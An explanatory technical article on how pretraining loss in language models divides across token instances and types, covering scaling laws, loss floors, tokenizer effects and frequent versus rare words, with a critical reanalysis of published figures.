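# Which tokens drive pretraining loss reductions in language models

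## Next-token loss and how an average is divided

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and gives a probability to every possible next piece, or token. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, it does this for billions or trillions of tokens. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. Developers track progress by the loss, which is the model's average error. Larger models that read more text reach a lower loss. But the average covers very different predictions, such as the end of a stock phrase, a closing bracket, or a surname that has not yet appeared. A fall in the average doesn't show which of these improved, so researchers study per-token loss to find out.

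Language models read text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, and punctuation marks. Before the model reads a text, a fixed program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens using a vocabulary that typically has tens of thousands of entries or more. "Token" can mean a token type, which is a vocabulary entry counted once however often it occurs, or a token instance, which is one occurrence in a text, with everything before it as context. The type "the" has an enormous number of instances, some easy to predict and some not.

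### Scoring one sentence

Suppose a tokenizer cuts "The capital of France is Paris." into seven tokens, and a model gives them these invented probabilities:

| Token instance | Probability the model gave it | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| capital | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| of | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| France | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| is | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Paris | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| . | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The loss on each instance is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The seven losses add up to 14.91 nats, and their average, 2.13 nats per token, is the model's cross-entropy on this sentence. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. The perplexity here is 8.4, meaning the model did about as well as if it had faced an even choice among 8.4 tokens each time. *Practical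 Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a baseline loss of ln *V* for a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of *V* entries. For a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, this baseline is 10.8 nats.

Because the loss is logarithmic, the change in a word's loss depends only on the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If the model raised "capital" from 0.002 to 0.004, its loss there would drop by 0.69 nats, the same as if it raised "is" from 0.4 to 0.8, even though it would still put 99.6% of its probability on words other than "capital". A model can therefore lower its loss a good deal without changing its top guess anywhere. The loss is also spread very unevenly across the sentence, with "capital" accounting for 42% of the total and "Paris", the word that completes the fact, for 2%.

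### Held-out text, the floor and scaling laws

A model trained on the same pages often enough can memorize them, which lowers its loss on those pages but not on other text. Researchers therefore measure loss on text held out of training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set aside 660 million tokens from a corpus of 22.9 billion. Newer test sets mix many sources. The one in *Byte Language Models* (2026) has 18,523 documents, including web pages, books, scientific papers, Reddit posts, code and Wikipedia articles. The mixture affects how much each kind of token counts in the average loss. For example, brackets count for more when a test set contains more code.

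Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used the smoothed training loss as an estimate of the test loss because their runs ended before the models had read the whole corpus once. The loss on each batch was therefore computed on new text, before the model trained on it. The estimate is fair as long as the corpus does not contain many copies of the same text.

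No predictor can bring the loss to zero. After "The capital of" a writer may go on with any of some two hundred countries, and even an ideal predictor would know only how often each one follows. The average loss of this ideal predictor is the entropy of the text, and it is the floor for every model. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) writes it, the expected loss of any model is exactly

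expected loss = entropy of the next token given its context + KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls this part of the loss the reducible loss and the other part, the entropy of the true distribution, the irreducible loss.

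Loss falls with scale along a smooth curve. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law, a relation in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another. The exponent for model size was about 0.076, so that each doubling of the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95; for the amount of data it was about 0.095. Their formulas had no floor, though they remarked that the curve had to flatten somewhere above zero. Hoffmann and colleagues, with more than 400 models, put one in:

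*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, *A* and *B* are fitted constants, and *E* is the loss floor, estimated at 1.69 nats per token.

Researchers call such formulas scaling laws, although they are only empirical regularities. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also found a good fit across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why loss follows a power law. One proposed explanation is that models acquire discrete skills one after another, starting with the most common.

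The floor is the least certain number in the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published plot, fitted the same formula and got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. This is 0.13 nats higher than the original estimate, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The difference matters when one subtracts the floor from a loss to find the reducible part. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the original formula with unrounded constants implies about 0.23 nats of reducible loss, and the corrected one about 0.16.

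Better fitting does not remove the problem. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from the literature and looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. When these curves were extended to much larger runs, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best model it measured, the leading open model Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, which would be about 7.5% above the limit on that text, but this floor is also an extrapolation. All of this uncertainty applies to any claim about how much of the *reducible* loss belongs to names, for example.

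### Dividing the fall

The difference between two measured losses needs no floor, and it divides exactly. Take a fixed evaluation text and put every token instance into one group and only one. Then

average loss = sum over groups of (share of tokens × mean loss in the group).

Each product is the group's loss contribution. Two models with the same tokenizer read the same tokens, so the shares stay put, and

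fall in average loss = sum over groups of (share of tokens × fall in the group's mean loss).

This decomposition assumes nothing about how models learn. With one token instance per group, it becomes the starting equation of Wang and colleagues, who write validation loss as the mean of the losses on single instances, and the rate at which it falls as the mean of the rates for those instances. The groups should be defined by the text rather than by the model's performance. If a group consists of tokens that are hard for the model to predict, its membership changes as the model improves, so the shares change along with the losses.

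An invented example, for two models on the same text:

| Group | Share of tokens | Fall in mean loss (nats) | Contribution to the fall (nats) | Part of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words (*the*, *of*, *is*) | 60% | 0.05 | 0.030 | 29% |
| Names | 5% | 0.80 | 0.040 | 38% |
| Everything else | 35% | 0.10 | 0.035 | 33% |
| All tokens | 100% | | 0.105 | 100% |

Names make up one in twenty tokens but account for 38% of the reduction in loss. The loss on each function word barely falls, but function words account for more than a quarter of the total reduction because a few very common words make up so much of any text (Zipf's law).

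The ranking can change with the mix of tokens in the test text. If names made up 3% of the text and "everything else" 37%, with the same improvement in each group as before, the total fall would be 0.091 nats. Names would supply 26% of it, the smallest share of the three groups, and "everything else" would supply the largest, 41%. The two models are unchanged, so a claim that names drive the improvement applies only to a particular test text.

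People often confuse three questions: which tokens account for most of the remaining loss, which improve most per occurrence, and which contribute most to the total fall. Suppose the better model in the table has a mean loss of 1.0 nat on function words, 4.0 on names and 2.4 on everything else. Names are still the hardest tokens to predict, and they improved most per occurrence and contributed most to the total fall. But they account for only 12% of the remaining loss, while "everything else" accounts for 51%.

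*Rho-1* (2024) recorded the loss on each token after every billion tokens of training, fitted a straight line to each token's losses, and sorted the tokens by the change along that line. On some tokens the loss fell by more than 0.2, and on others it rose by more than 0.2. The rest changed less than that and ended either below the model's average loss or above it. A token whose loss stays high accounts for much of the remaining loss but almost none of the reduction. Its loss may not have much room to fall either, because it may already be near its minimum, as with the choice of country after "The capital of". Tokens whose loss rises subtract from the total reduction, so the contributions of the improving groups can add up to more than 100% of it.

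*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two models can have the same validation loss while their losses on individual tokens have quite different spreads.

### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Everything so far assumes one tokenizer. A second model, with a smaller vocabulary, might split the sentence about Paris into ten tokens. If it gave the whole sentence the same probability as the first model did, its total loss would still be 14.91 nats, but its loss per token would be 1.49 instead of 2.13. It would look much better even though its prediction was no better. Kaplan and colleagues warned for this reason that the constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning.

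The remedy is to divide the total by something that belongs to the text, such as its words or its bytes (in plain English text a byte is one character). As *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) puts the principle, the amount of information in a test text is the same however one segments it. The conversion is

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss in nats per token ÷ ln 2).

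The example sentence is 31 bytes long, and its total loss is 21.5 bits, or 0.69 bits per byte, with either tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes a widely used library for testing language models that reports bits per byte alongside perplexity per word and per byte.

Bits per byte also has a limit: it can differ between models that have learned nothing and should score the same. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) computed it for untrained models that give every token the same probability. The scores varied with vocabulary size and were best near 24,000 entries on English web text. This happens because a vocabulary built from real text already contains common strings as single tokens, which gives the model an advantage before any training. They also prove that no measure can avoid this while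 still giving equal scores to equal predictions and the best score only to the true distribution.

The share of tokens that fall into each group also depends on the tokenizer. A surname may be one token in one vocabulary and three in another, so the share of tokens that are names changes. A fair comparison across tokenizers has to add up the loss over each name in the same text.

### What a falling loss records

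Hoffmann and colleagues published a coarse division of this kind. They measured the loss of two models, Chinchilla and Gopher, on nineteen parts of the Pile, a public collection of texts. Gopher is older and has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla, but was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla's loss was highest on a set of mathematics problems, at 1.111 bits per byte, and lowest on code from GitHub, at 0.337. Chinchilla improved most over Gopher on old books from Project Gutenberg, where the loss fell from 0.656 to 0.548. On general web pages, it fell only from 0.691 to 0.667.

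Chinchilla may have become better at predicting long stretches of old-fashioned prose. Its training text, 30% of which was books, may also have included copies of the old books it was tested on. Either would lower its loss on those books.

Researchers disagree more broadly about what drives the fall in loss. Some think most of the reduction comes from learning facts, formatting conventions and rare strings, such as the text of a licence, the layout of a citation or the name of a minor official. Others think it comes mainly from better modelling of what produced the text, such as the grammar of the language, the steps of an argument or the rules of arithmetic.

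Indirect evidence suggests that a small reduction in loss can matter, and that much of a difference in loss may have no effect on accuracy. Henighan and colleagues found, for images rather than text, that larger models kept getting better at classification even after their predictive loss had nearly stopped falling. They concluded that significant meaning may lie in the "last few bits". Schaeffer and Koyejo split the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into the loss from answering with one of the listed options at all and the loss from picking the right one. Across 49 released models, most of the difference between models in bits per byte came from the first part, which has no effect on accuracy. But the models used different tokenizers, and the gap between a small model and a large one may divide differently.

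The two views can both be partly right, and sorting tokens by kind is not enough to tell them apart. "Paris" completes a fact, but a model also needs some grammar to give any city a high probability at that point. In "17 + 25 = 42", the model may produce the last number by recalling a memorized line or by adding, and the loss is the same if the probability is the same.

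## How loss is spread over individual tokens

One way to start is to record the loss on every token instance and count how many losses are small and how many are large. This is simpler than sorting tokens into names, facts or brackets, which requires someone to decide what belongs where. Michaud, Liu and colleagues did this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) for Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile. They tested seven models, ranging from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. The parameter counts exclude the parameters that convert tokens to and from numbers.

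By far the most common loss was close to zero, and larger models had near-zero loss on more tokens. But these tokens contributed little to the average loss. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, depending on the model's size. A loss of 5 bits means the model gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 32, and a loss of 10 bits means 1 in 1,024.

### The two curves

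Michaud and colleagues plotted the losses in two ways. The curve *p*(*L*) is a smoothed histogram: its height at a loss *L* gives how common that loss is, and the area under it is 1. The curve *L*·*p*(*L*) multiplies each height by the loss itself, so the area under it is the average loss. An invented example, with five possible losses instead of a continuous range:

| Loss *L* (bits) | Smaller model: share of tokens | Smaller model: *L* × share | Larger model: share of tokens | Larger model: *L* × share |
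|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 0.04 | 48% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.45 | 14% | 0.42 |
| 7 | 20% | 1.40 | 15% | 1.05 |
| 12 | 5% | 0.60 | 3% | 0.36 |
| All tokens | 100% | 2.69 | 100% | 2.08 |

In the smaller model, the tokens with a loss of 0.1 bits make up 40% of the text and 1.5% of the total loss. Those with a loss of 7 bits make up 20% of the text and 52% of the total loss. The loss on a 0.1-bit token can fall by at most 0.1 bits, so nearly all further reduction has to come from the harder tokens.

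A token changes rows when its loss changes, so the curves don't show which tokens improved. The larger model's column would be the same whether 8% of the tokens had dropped straight from the three hardest rows to 0.1 bits or 25% of the tokens had each moved up the table by one row. Finding out which happened requires following the same tokens from one model to the next.

Michaud and colleagues also plotted the curves for the four smallest models at 143 points during training. The share of tokens with near-zero loss grew over training, much as it did with model size. Besides the peak near zero, the losses had no second peak at a high value, as they might if a model either solved a token or didn't. On most tokens the loss improved at several model sizes, which they take as a sign that several separate skills help with the prediction.

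### Following the same tokens through training

*Rho-1* tracked the loss on individual tokens while training TinyLlama, an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion more tokens from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens of training, it measured the loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens.

The change in a token's loss is the value of its fitted line at the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) minus the value at the first. A change of 0.2 nats means that the probability of the correct token rose or fell by a factor of about 1.22.

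| Class | Rule | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fitted change below −0.2 | 26% |
| Rises | Fitted change above +0.2 | 12% |
| Stays low | Change within ±0.2, last loss no higher than the model's average | 51% |
| Stays high | Change within ±0.2, last loss above the average | 11% |

The paper labels the falling class "high to low", but a token whose loss falls from 9 to 8 belongs to it too.

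Loss fell notably on only about a quarter of the tokens. The model had already been trained on a great deal of text, so half the tokens had a low loss from the start. A model with random parameters begins with a high loss on nearly every token, so its loss would fall notably on far more of them.

Some of the sorting may also be due to chance, because many of the losses fluctuated widely between checkpoints. If a token's loss had no trend but varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.25, a line fitted through 16 checkpoints would still show a change beyond ±0.2 about a third of the time, as often upward as downward. So part of the 12% that rose, and perhaps a similar number of those that fell, may not have changed in any lasting way. Michaud and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their curves for single tokens, because they had only one training run per model size.

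A straight line also fits a sudden drop poorly. If a token's loss stayed flat and then fell by 0.5 at the last checkpoint, the fitted change would be only about −0.17, and the token would count as unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that token losses drop in steps, and they describe them with a different curve.

The examples in *Rho-1* come from untidy pages. One, a forum thread about an admissions test, contains all four classes and mixes algebra with usernames, dates and post counts. Most of the tokens with unusually unstable losses came from text such as timetables, bibliographic references and strings of odd symbols. In ordinary prose, the loss also fluctuated on conjunctions, word endings and punctuation. *Rho-1* uses these observations to argue for training only on selected tokens.

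### A comparison from 2026

Pythia and TinyLlama are small, early models. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also uses small models, but it is more recent and covers far more text. The researchers trained pairs of models that differed in the magnitude of their parameters' random starting values. Smaller starting values gave a lower loss, and the researchers used 4 billion validation tokens to find where the improvement occurred.

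Most tokens barely changed or got slightly worse, while a minority improved a great deal. Hang and colleagues then ranked the tokens by difficulty, defined as the average of the two models' losses, and split them into ten equal groups. If they had used only the worse model's loss, tokens on which that model happened to do badly would have filled the hardest groups and made the gains there look larger. The gain peaked on moderately to highly difficult tokens. The hardest tokens, typically noisy fragments or rare symbols, improved less.

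They measured the gain on each token by

gain = 2(*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (*p*₁ + *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the better and the worse model gave to the correct token. If *d* is the difference between the two losses in nats, this equals 2 tanh(*d*/2). For small differences it is almost the same as *d*, but it can never exceed 2. An improvement of 5 nats counts as 1.97. The group with the highest average gain is therefore not necessarily the one that contributes most to the fall in loss, because the formula shrinks large changes.

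Hang and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes from tokens that require reasoning from context. Their main example is a short derivation about a quadratic function, in which the better model was better at predicting the derivative, the slope and the critical point. One passage is weak evidence for a claim about 4 billion tokens. They also compared two ways of starting training, and a larger model or more data could reduce loss on different tokens.

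### Why a loss stays high

Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.005, a loss of 5.3 nats, in three places:

- A writer has put "The capital of" and goes on with "Peru".
- The text reads "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and the next word is "Ouagadougou".
- A scanning error has turned "Paris" into "Pans".

The model lacks the knowledge to predict "Ouagadougou", and more training could bring the loss on it close to zero. A probability of 0.005 may already be right for "Peru", which is one of about two hundred possible countries. The scanning error is also nearly unpredictable, but unlike the choice of Peru, it is unrelated to what the text is about.

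The loss is 5.3 nats each time. How much of it a better model could remove depends on the probability an ideal predictor would give the token, which we can't determine from a single occurrence. We also can't estimate that probability by counting how often each continuation follows, because most long contexts occur only once.

Comparison with a stronger model gives some evidence of whether a token's loss can be reduced. If the stronger model easily predicts "Ouagadougou" where the weaker one fails, the weaker model was missing something that can be learned. If both fail, the token may be unpredictable, or neither model may have learned the relevant fact. The spread of a model's probabilities also helps a little. A model that puts 95% on the wrong city is mistaken, but one that spreads its probability over many cities may either have learned too little or be reading a text that leaves the city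 open.

*Rho-1* attributes the 11% of tokens whose loss stayed high to probable randomness in the text, but randomness can be hard to judge. One of its examples of unstable tokens comes from a forum post that contains a compressed drawing of a pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The drawing is a long string of digits, dollar signs and the letters "b" and "o". It looks like gibberish, but a model that had learned the notation and the common patterns could predict part of it.

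Researchers can get around the problem by adding the noise themselves. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) replaced tokens at 128 positions and measured the loss with GPT-2-large, an older model trained on clean text. The original tokens had a mean loss of 4.0, random replacements 17.4, and more predictable replacements 6.6. The random replacements had a higher loss than guessing evenly over the whole vocabulary would give, because a trained model assigns almost no probability to tokens that don't fit. A loss of 6.6 is common in genuine text, so a filter that removed only tokens with extreme losses would miss many of the more predictable replacements.

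These errors can also do more harm than you would expect from their loss. Each token is first a prediction target and then part of the context for later tokens. Random replacements damaged training more than predictable ones when the noise affected only the targets, but predictable replacements did more damage when it affected only the context. The reversal also appeared in further training of two newer models, SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen3-1.7B, in each of three repeated runs.

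High-loss tokens can also be important ones. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examined the loss of a model trained on long written-out solutions that other models had produced. After training, the loss on these solutions was low for most tokens and high for a small remainder. Among the 10% of tokens with the highest loss, the most frequent marked logical turns in the argument rather than the details of a step. However, this was fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training than pretraining, on text far more uniform than web pages. Frequency alone is also weak evidence, because words that link sentences are common everywhere. One would have to check whether they are more common among the high-loss tokens than in the text as a whole.

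### Loss and rank

A token's loss can fall without changing the model's first choice. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that a correct token with a probability of 0.28 may rank first or may rank below two wrong tokens, with the same loss in both cases. A token with a probability above 0.5 must already rank first, so reducing its remaining loss, which is less than 1 bit, cannot change its rank. A token with a loss of 8 bits has a probability of 0.4%, and halving its gap to the top choice, measured in bits, would still usually leave another token in first place. Tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits supply most of Pythia's average loss, so much of a reduction in loss could come from correct tokens that still don't rank first.

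Yue and colleagues measured how the correct token's rank changes with scale in 24 models from four families, including Pythia and the newer Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They counted how often the correct token was among a model's *k* highest-ranked tokens. For *k* up to about 100, the negative logarithm of this hit rate fell as a power law in model size. On Wikipedia text, the exponent for Qwen2.5 was 0.077 at *k* = 1, close to the 0.085 for loss. Over a whole test text, a model's probabilities and first choices therefore improve at similar rates, although on any one token, one can improve without the other.

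For the top hundred, the exponent was 0.193. Each doubling of the parameters multiplied the negative logarithm of the hit rate by 0.87 for the top hundred and by 0.95 for first place. By this measure, correct tokens enter the top hundred faster than they reach first place as models grow. A program that always picks the top-ranked token would not benefit from many of these improvements.

*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* goes further and argues that ranking is the only part of the loss that follows a power law. It splits the loss into three terms. Suppose the correct token ranks first on 60% of tokens, always with a probability of 0.6, and second on the other 40%, always with a probability of 0.2. The average loss is 0.95 nats, which divides as follows:

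- Error-entropy, 0.67 nats, is the entropy of the 60% and 40% shares. It depends only on ranks.
- Self-alignment, 0.05 nats, is the KL divergence between those shares and the two probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1, which gives 75% and 25%.
- The confidence term, 0.22 nats, is the negative logarithm of the sum of the two probabilities, 0.8.

Across 32 models, error-entropy fitted a power law slightly better than the full loss did, with *R*² values of 0.86 and 0.84 on Wikipedia text (1 is a perfect fit). But within the Qwen family, self-alignment also followed a power law closely, with an *R*² of 0.94 on the same text. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that only the ranking improves predictably with size.

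## Frequent words and rare words

A program can sort tokens by frequency just by counting them, without any judgement about meaning. Common words are usually easier to predict, but they occur so often that their losses add up. Rare words have a high loss each time but seldom occur. When a larger model reaches a lower average loss, most of the improvement could therefore come from either kind, and two papers on this question seem at first to contradict each other.

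### Zipf's law

In any long text, a few words appear constantly and most others hardly ever. Zipf's law is the usual approximation to this pattern. In its standard form, the *k*th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/*k* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024, *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*). The second most common word then occurs half as often as the first, and the hundredth occurs a hundredth as often.

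Suppose a language has 50,000 words that follow Zipf's law exactly. Their shares must add up to 1, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000 is about 11.4, so the share of the *k*th most common word is 1/(11.4*k*). A model that ignored context and gave each word a probability equal to its share would have a loss of ln(11.4*k*) on the *k*th word.

| Rank *k* | Share of the text covered by words up to this rank | Loss on the word at this rank (nats) |
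|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 26% | 4.7 |
| 100 | 46% | 7.0 |
| 500 | 60% | 8.6 |
| 2,500 | 74% | 10.3 |
| 5,100 | 80% | 11.0 |
| 50,000 | 100% | 13.3 |

Real text comes close to the middle column. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) counted the words in FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. The 500 most common words made up about 58% of the text, and the 2,500 most common made up 74%.

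As words get rarer, their loss per occurrence rises much more slowly than their frequency falls. In the example, the word ranked 2,500 has about four times the loss of the top word per occurrence, but it occurs 1/2,500 as often, so it adds only about 1/600 as much to the total. The 2,500 most common words, 5% of the vocabulary, account for 59% of this simple model's loss. A real language model also uses context, which may help more with some words than with others, so the share of its loss that comes from common words has to be measured.

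### Loss by token type

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measured how often each token type occurred and its mean loss in Paloma, a test set of 124 million tokens from 546 domains, such as individual websites, Reddit forums and programming languages. On text from 100 large websites, the Pythia model with about 7 billion parameters had a lower mean loss on frequent types than on rare ones, but a much larger total loss. About 5% of the types accounted for roughly half of the total loss.

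Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 entries, so 5% is again about 2,500. Magnusson and colleagues ordered the types by their ID numbers, which a tokenizer assigns roughly from common to rare based on its own training text. These numbers correlated only loosely with frequency in the test text (−0.52 on average). The 2,500 most common types in the test text would probably account for more than half of the loss.

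Loss on some types also got worse with scale. The 7-billion-parameter model had a lower average loss than the 1-billion-parameter model in every domain, but the smaller model had a lower mean loss on between 8.5% and 32.1% of the types, depending on the source. These were mostly rare types, though even among the thousand types with the lowest ID numbers, the smaller model was better on around 10%. The causes seem to vary. In one source, the larger model's loss on "schedule" rose during training while the smaller model's stayed flat. In another, the larger model's loss on "exchanged" stayed flat while the smaller model's fell.

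Some of these reversals must be due to chance. When a type occurs only a handful of times in a test text, either model can happen to predict it better, and the 32.1% comes from a fairly small collection of tweets. Magnusson and colleagues reply that noise can't explain the reversals among common types. In a collection of international English, the pronoun "I" occurred 14,703 times, and the smaller model still predicted it better. The rare types that get worse account for so little of the total loss that they barely affect the average.

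### What a larger vocabulary changes

In the main experiment, Kim trained small models on the same 40 billion characters of text with vocabularies of four sizes, using five random seeds for each size. Each model had 85 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers. When a vocabulary split a word into pieces, Kim added up the losses on the pieces to compare the vocabularies word by word.

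| Vocabulary size | Average loss (nats) | Mean loss on the 2,500 most common words (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 24,000 | 3.179 | 4.074 |
| 49,000 | 3.163 | 4.031 |
| 98,000 | 3.147 | 4.001 |
| 196,000 | 3.136 | 3.977 |

The smallest vocabulary already had a single token for nearly all of the 2,500 common words, so enlarging it added mainly rare entries. The loss on the common words still fell by about 0.1 nats, while the loss on rare words rose. The average loss fell because the common words accounted for almost 80% of the total. The pattern was the same on OpenWebText, a less carefully filtered collection, where the common words accounted for about 75%.

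Vocabulary size has a small effect on the average loss. Making the vocabulary eight times larger lowered the loss by 0.043 nats, and doubling the learning rate (the size of the training steps) at the smallest vocabulary lowered it nearly as much, by 0.038. But the larger vocabulary gave a lower loss at each of the five learning rates that Kim tried.

A larger vocabulary also adds parameters, which could account for the gain. To test this, Kim trained a model with 49,000 entries and 124 million parameters in total, about the same as the 122 million of the model with 24,000 entries. Its loss was 3.563, far worse than the smaller-vocabulary model's 3.179. Kim concludes that the added parameters matter little. The comparison can't show that, because Kim kept the total down by making the whole network narrower, and a narrower network does worse whatever its vocabulary.

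Kim's own explanation is that a larger vocabulary makes the text simpler to describe. Multiplying the number of tokens by the entropy of their frequencies gives roughly the size of the text after compression by a program that uses only those frequencies. For 45.7 billion bytes of FineWeb-Edu, this estimate fell from 10.74 billion bytes with the smallest vocabulary to 10.16 billion with the largest. The tokens then already capture more of the text's regularity, so the model has less to learn.

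#### The norm-constraint test

Kim then tried to show that models benefit from the uneven frequencies. A language model stores an output vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token type. To predict the next token, it multiplies its summary of the context by each output vector, and a larger product means a higher probability. Lengthening a vector increases the product when the vector points in roughly the same direction as the summary. Frequent tokens tend to develop long vectors during training, which tends to raise the probabilities the model assigns them.

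Kim removed this advantage by forcing every input and output vector to length 1, the average length in the ordinary model. Loss on the 2,500 common words and average loss both rose, and accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell. Kim takes this as proof that exploiting the uneven frequencies causes the lower loss.

The test shows that the model uses vector length. But the constraint removes one number per token type that the model could have used for any purpose, and restricting a network usually raises its loss. A better comparison would restrict the vectors just as much but give the model a separate way to record each token's frequency. If the loss then returned to normal, the original increase would probably be due to lost frequency information.

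Kim also argues that common words explain why lower loss goes with better test scores. Average accuracy on several tests rose from 54.5% to 57% between the smallest and largest vocabularies, and the 2,500 words make up 72% to 78% of the text in those tests. But they make up about the same share of most English prose, so the overlap would be there even if the answers depended entirely on rarer words.

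### Do larger models gain mainly on frequent words?

According to Kim, making the model larger has the same effect as enlarging the vocabulary, because it mainly improves the prediction of frequent words. As evidence, Kim gives the average losses of three Pythia models tested on Paloma and the share of each model's total loss that falls on the 2,500 most common words in FineWeb-Edu. Multiplying the average loss by this share gives the contribution of those words, and the remainder comes from everything else.

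| Pythia model | Average loss (nats) | Share of loss on frequent words | Contribution of frequent words (nats) | Contribution of everything else (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 4.32 | about 48% | 2.07 | 2.25 |
| 1 billion | 2.51 | about 70% | 1.76 | 0.75 |
| 6.9 billion | 2.26 | about 70% | 1.58 | 0.68 |

From the smallest model to the middle one, the average loss falls by 1.81 nats. Frequent words account for 2.07 − 1.76 = 0.31 nats of this, or about 17%, and everything else accounts for 83%. This is the opposite of Kim's claim. From the middle model to the largest, the average loss falls by only 0.25 nats. Frequent words make up about 70% of the loss in both models, so they also account for about 70% of the fall.

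The 70% estimate is sensitive to rounding, because Kim gives both shares only as "almost 70%". If the shares were 70.5% for the middle model and 69.5% for the largest, frequent words would supply 80% of the fall, and if they were reversed, 60%. The largest model's loss is nine times the fall, so each percentage point of difference between the shares changes the estimate by about nine points. The 17% estimate is much less sensitive because it is a share of a large fall.

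Kim also reports results for OLMo-2, a newer family of open models. From 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, average loss fell from 2.35 to 2.12 nats, while the share of loss from frequent words rose from 71% to 72.5%. The contribution of frequent words therefore fell from 1.67 to 1.54 nats, which accounts for 0.13 of the 0.23-nat reduction, or 57%. Elsewhere the same paper gives the average losses as 2.22 and 2.00 nats, which also yield 57%, but this figure is as sensitive to rounding as the one for Pythia.

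Frequent words supplied more than half of the improvement between the OLMo-2 models because they accounted for most of the loss to begin with. Their contribution to the loss fell by 8%, while that of everything else fell by 14%. Kim treats the large share of the loss on frequent words as evidence that they drive the improvement, but a group's share rises only when its loss falls proportionally less than the rest.

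#### Is the smallest model an outlier?

The 17% depends on the smallest model's loss of 4.32 nats, which is doubtful. Each model is about seven times the size of the next smaller one, but loss falls by 1.81 nats from the smallest to the middle model and by only 0.25 nats from the middle to the largest. A power law fitted to the two larger models would put the smallest model's loss at about 2.8 nats.

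Kim's own small models have as many parameters as this Pythia model, excluding the input and output embeddings. They were trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, against Pythia's 300 billion, and reached a loss of less than 3.2 nats. The comparison is rough because they were tested on educational web pages, which may be easier to predict than Paloma's mixture. Still, it is surprising that their loss was more than a nat lower after training on a fortieth as much text.

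The oddity is in the contribution from everything other than frequent words, which drops from 2.25 to 0.75 nats and then barely changes. The contribution from frequent words falls fairly smoothly, from 2.07 to 1.76 to 1.58 nats. If the contribution from everything else had changed by the same factor in both steps, it would have been 0.84 nats in the smallest model. That model's average loss would then have been 2.91 nats, and frequent words would have accounted for 79% of the first fall in loss instead of 17%.

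Magnusson and colleagues tested the same three model sizes on Paloma and found that the gaps between them were very similar from source to source. This makes it less likely that the small model's average was raised by a few kinds of text on which it failed badly. A measurement error is still possible. Until someone repeats the calculation, the comparisons between the larger models are safer to rely on.

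#### Why the mean for frequent words is above the average

Kim also reports that the three Pythia models have mean losses of 4.48, 3.76 and 3.38 nats on the 2,500 frequent words. Each is higher than the same model's average over all tokens, although Magnusson and colleagues found that frequent types have lower losses.

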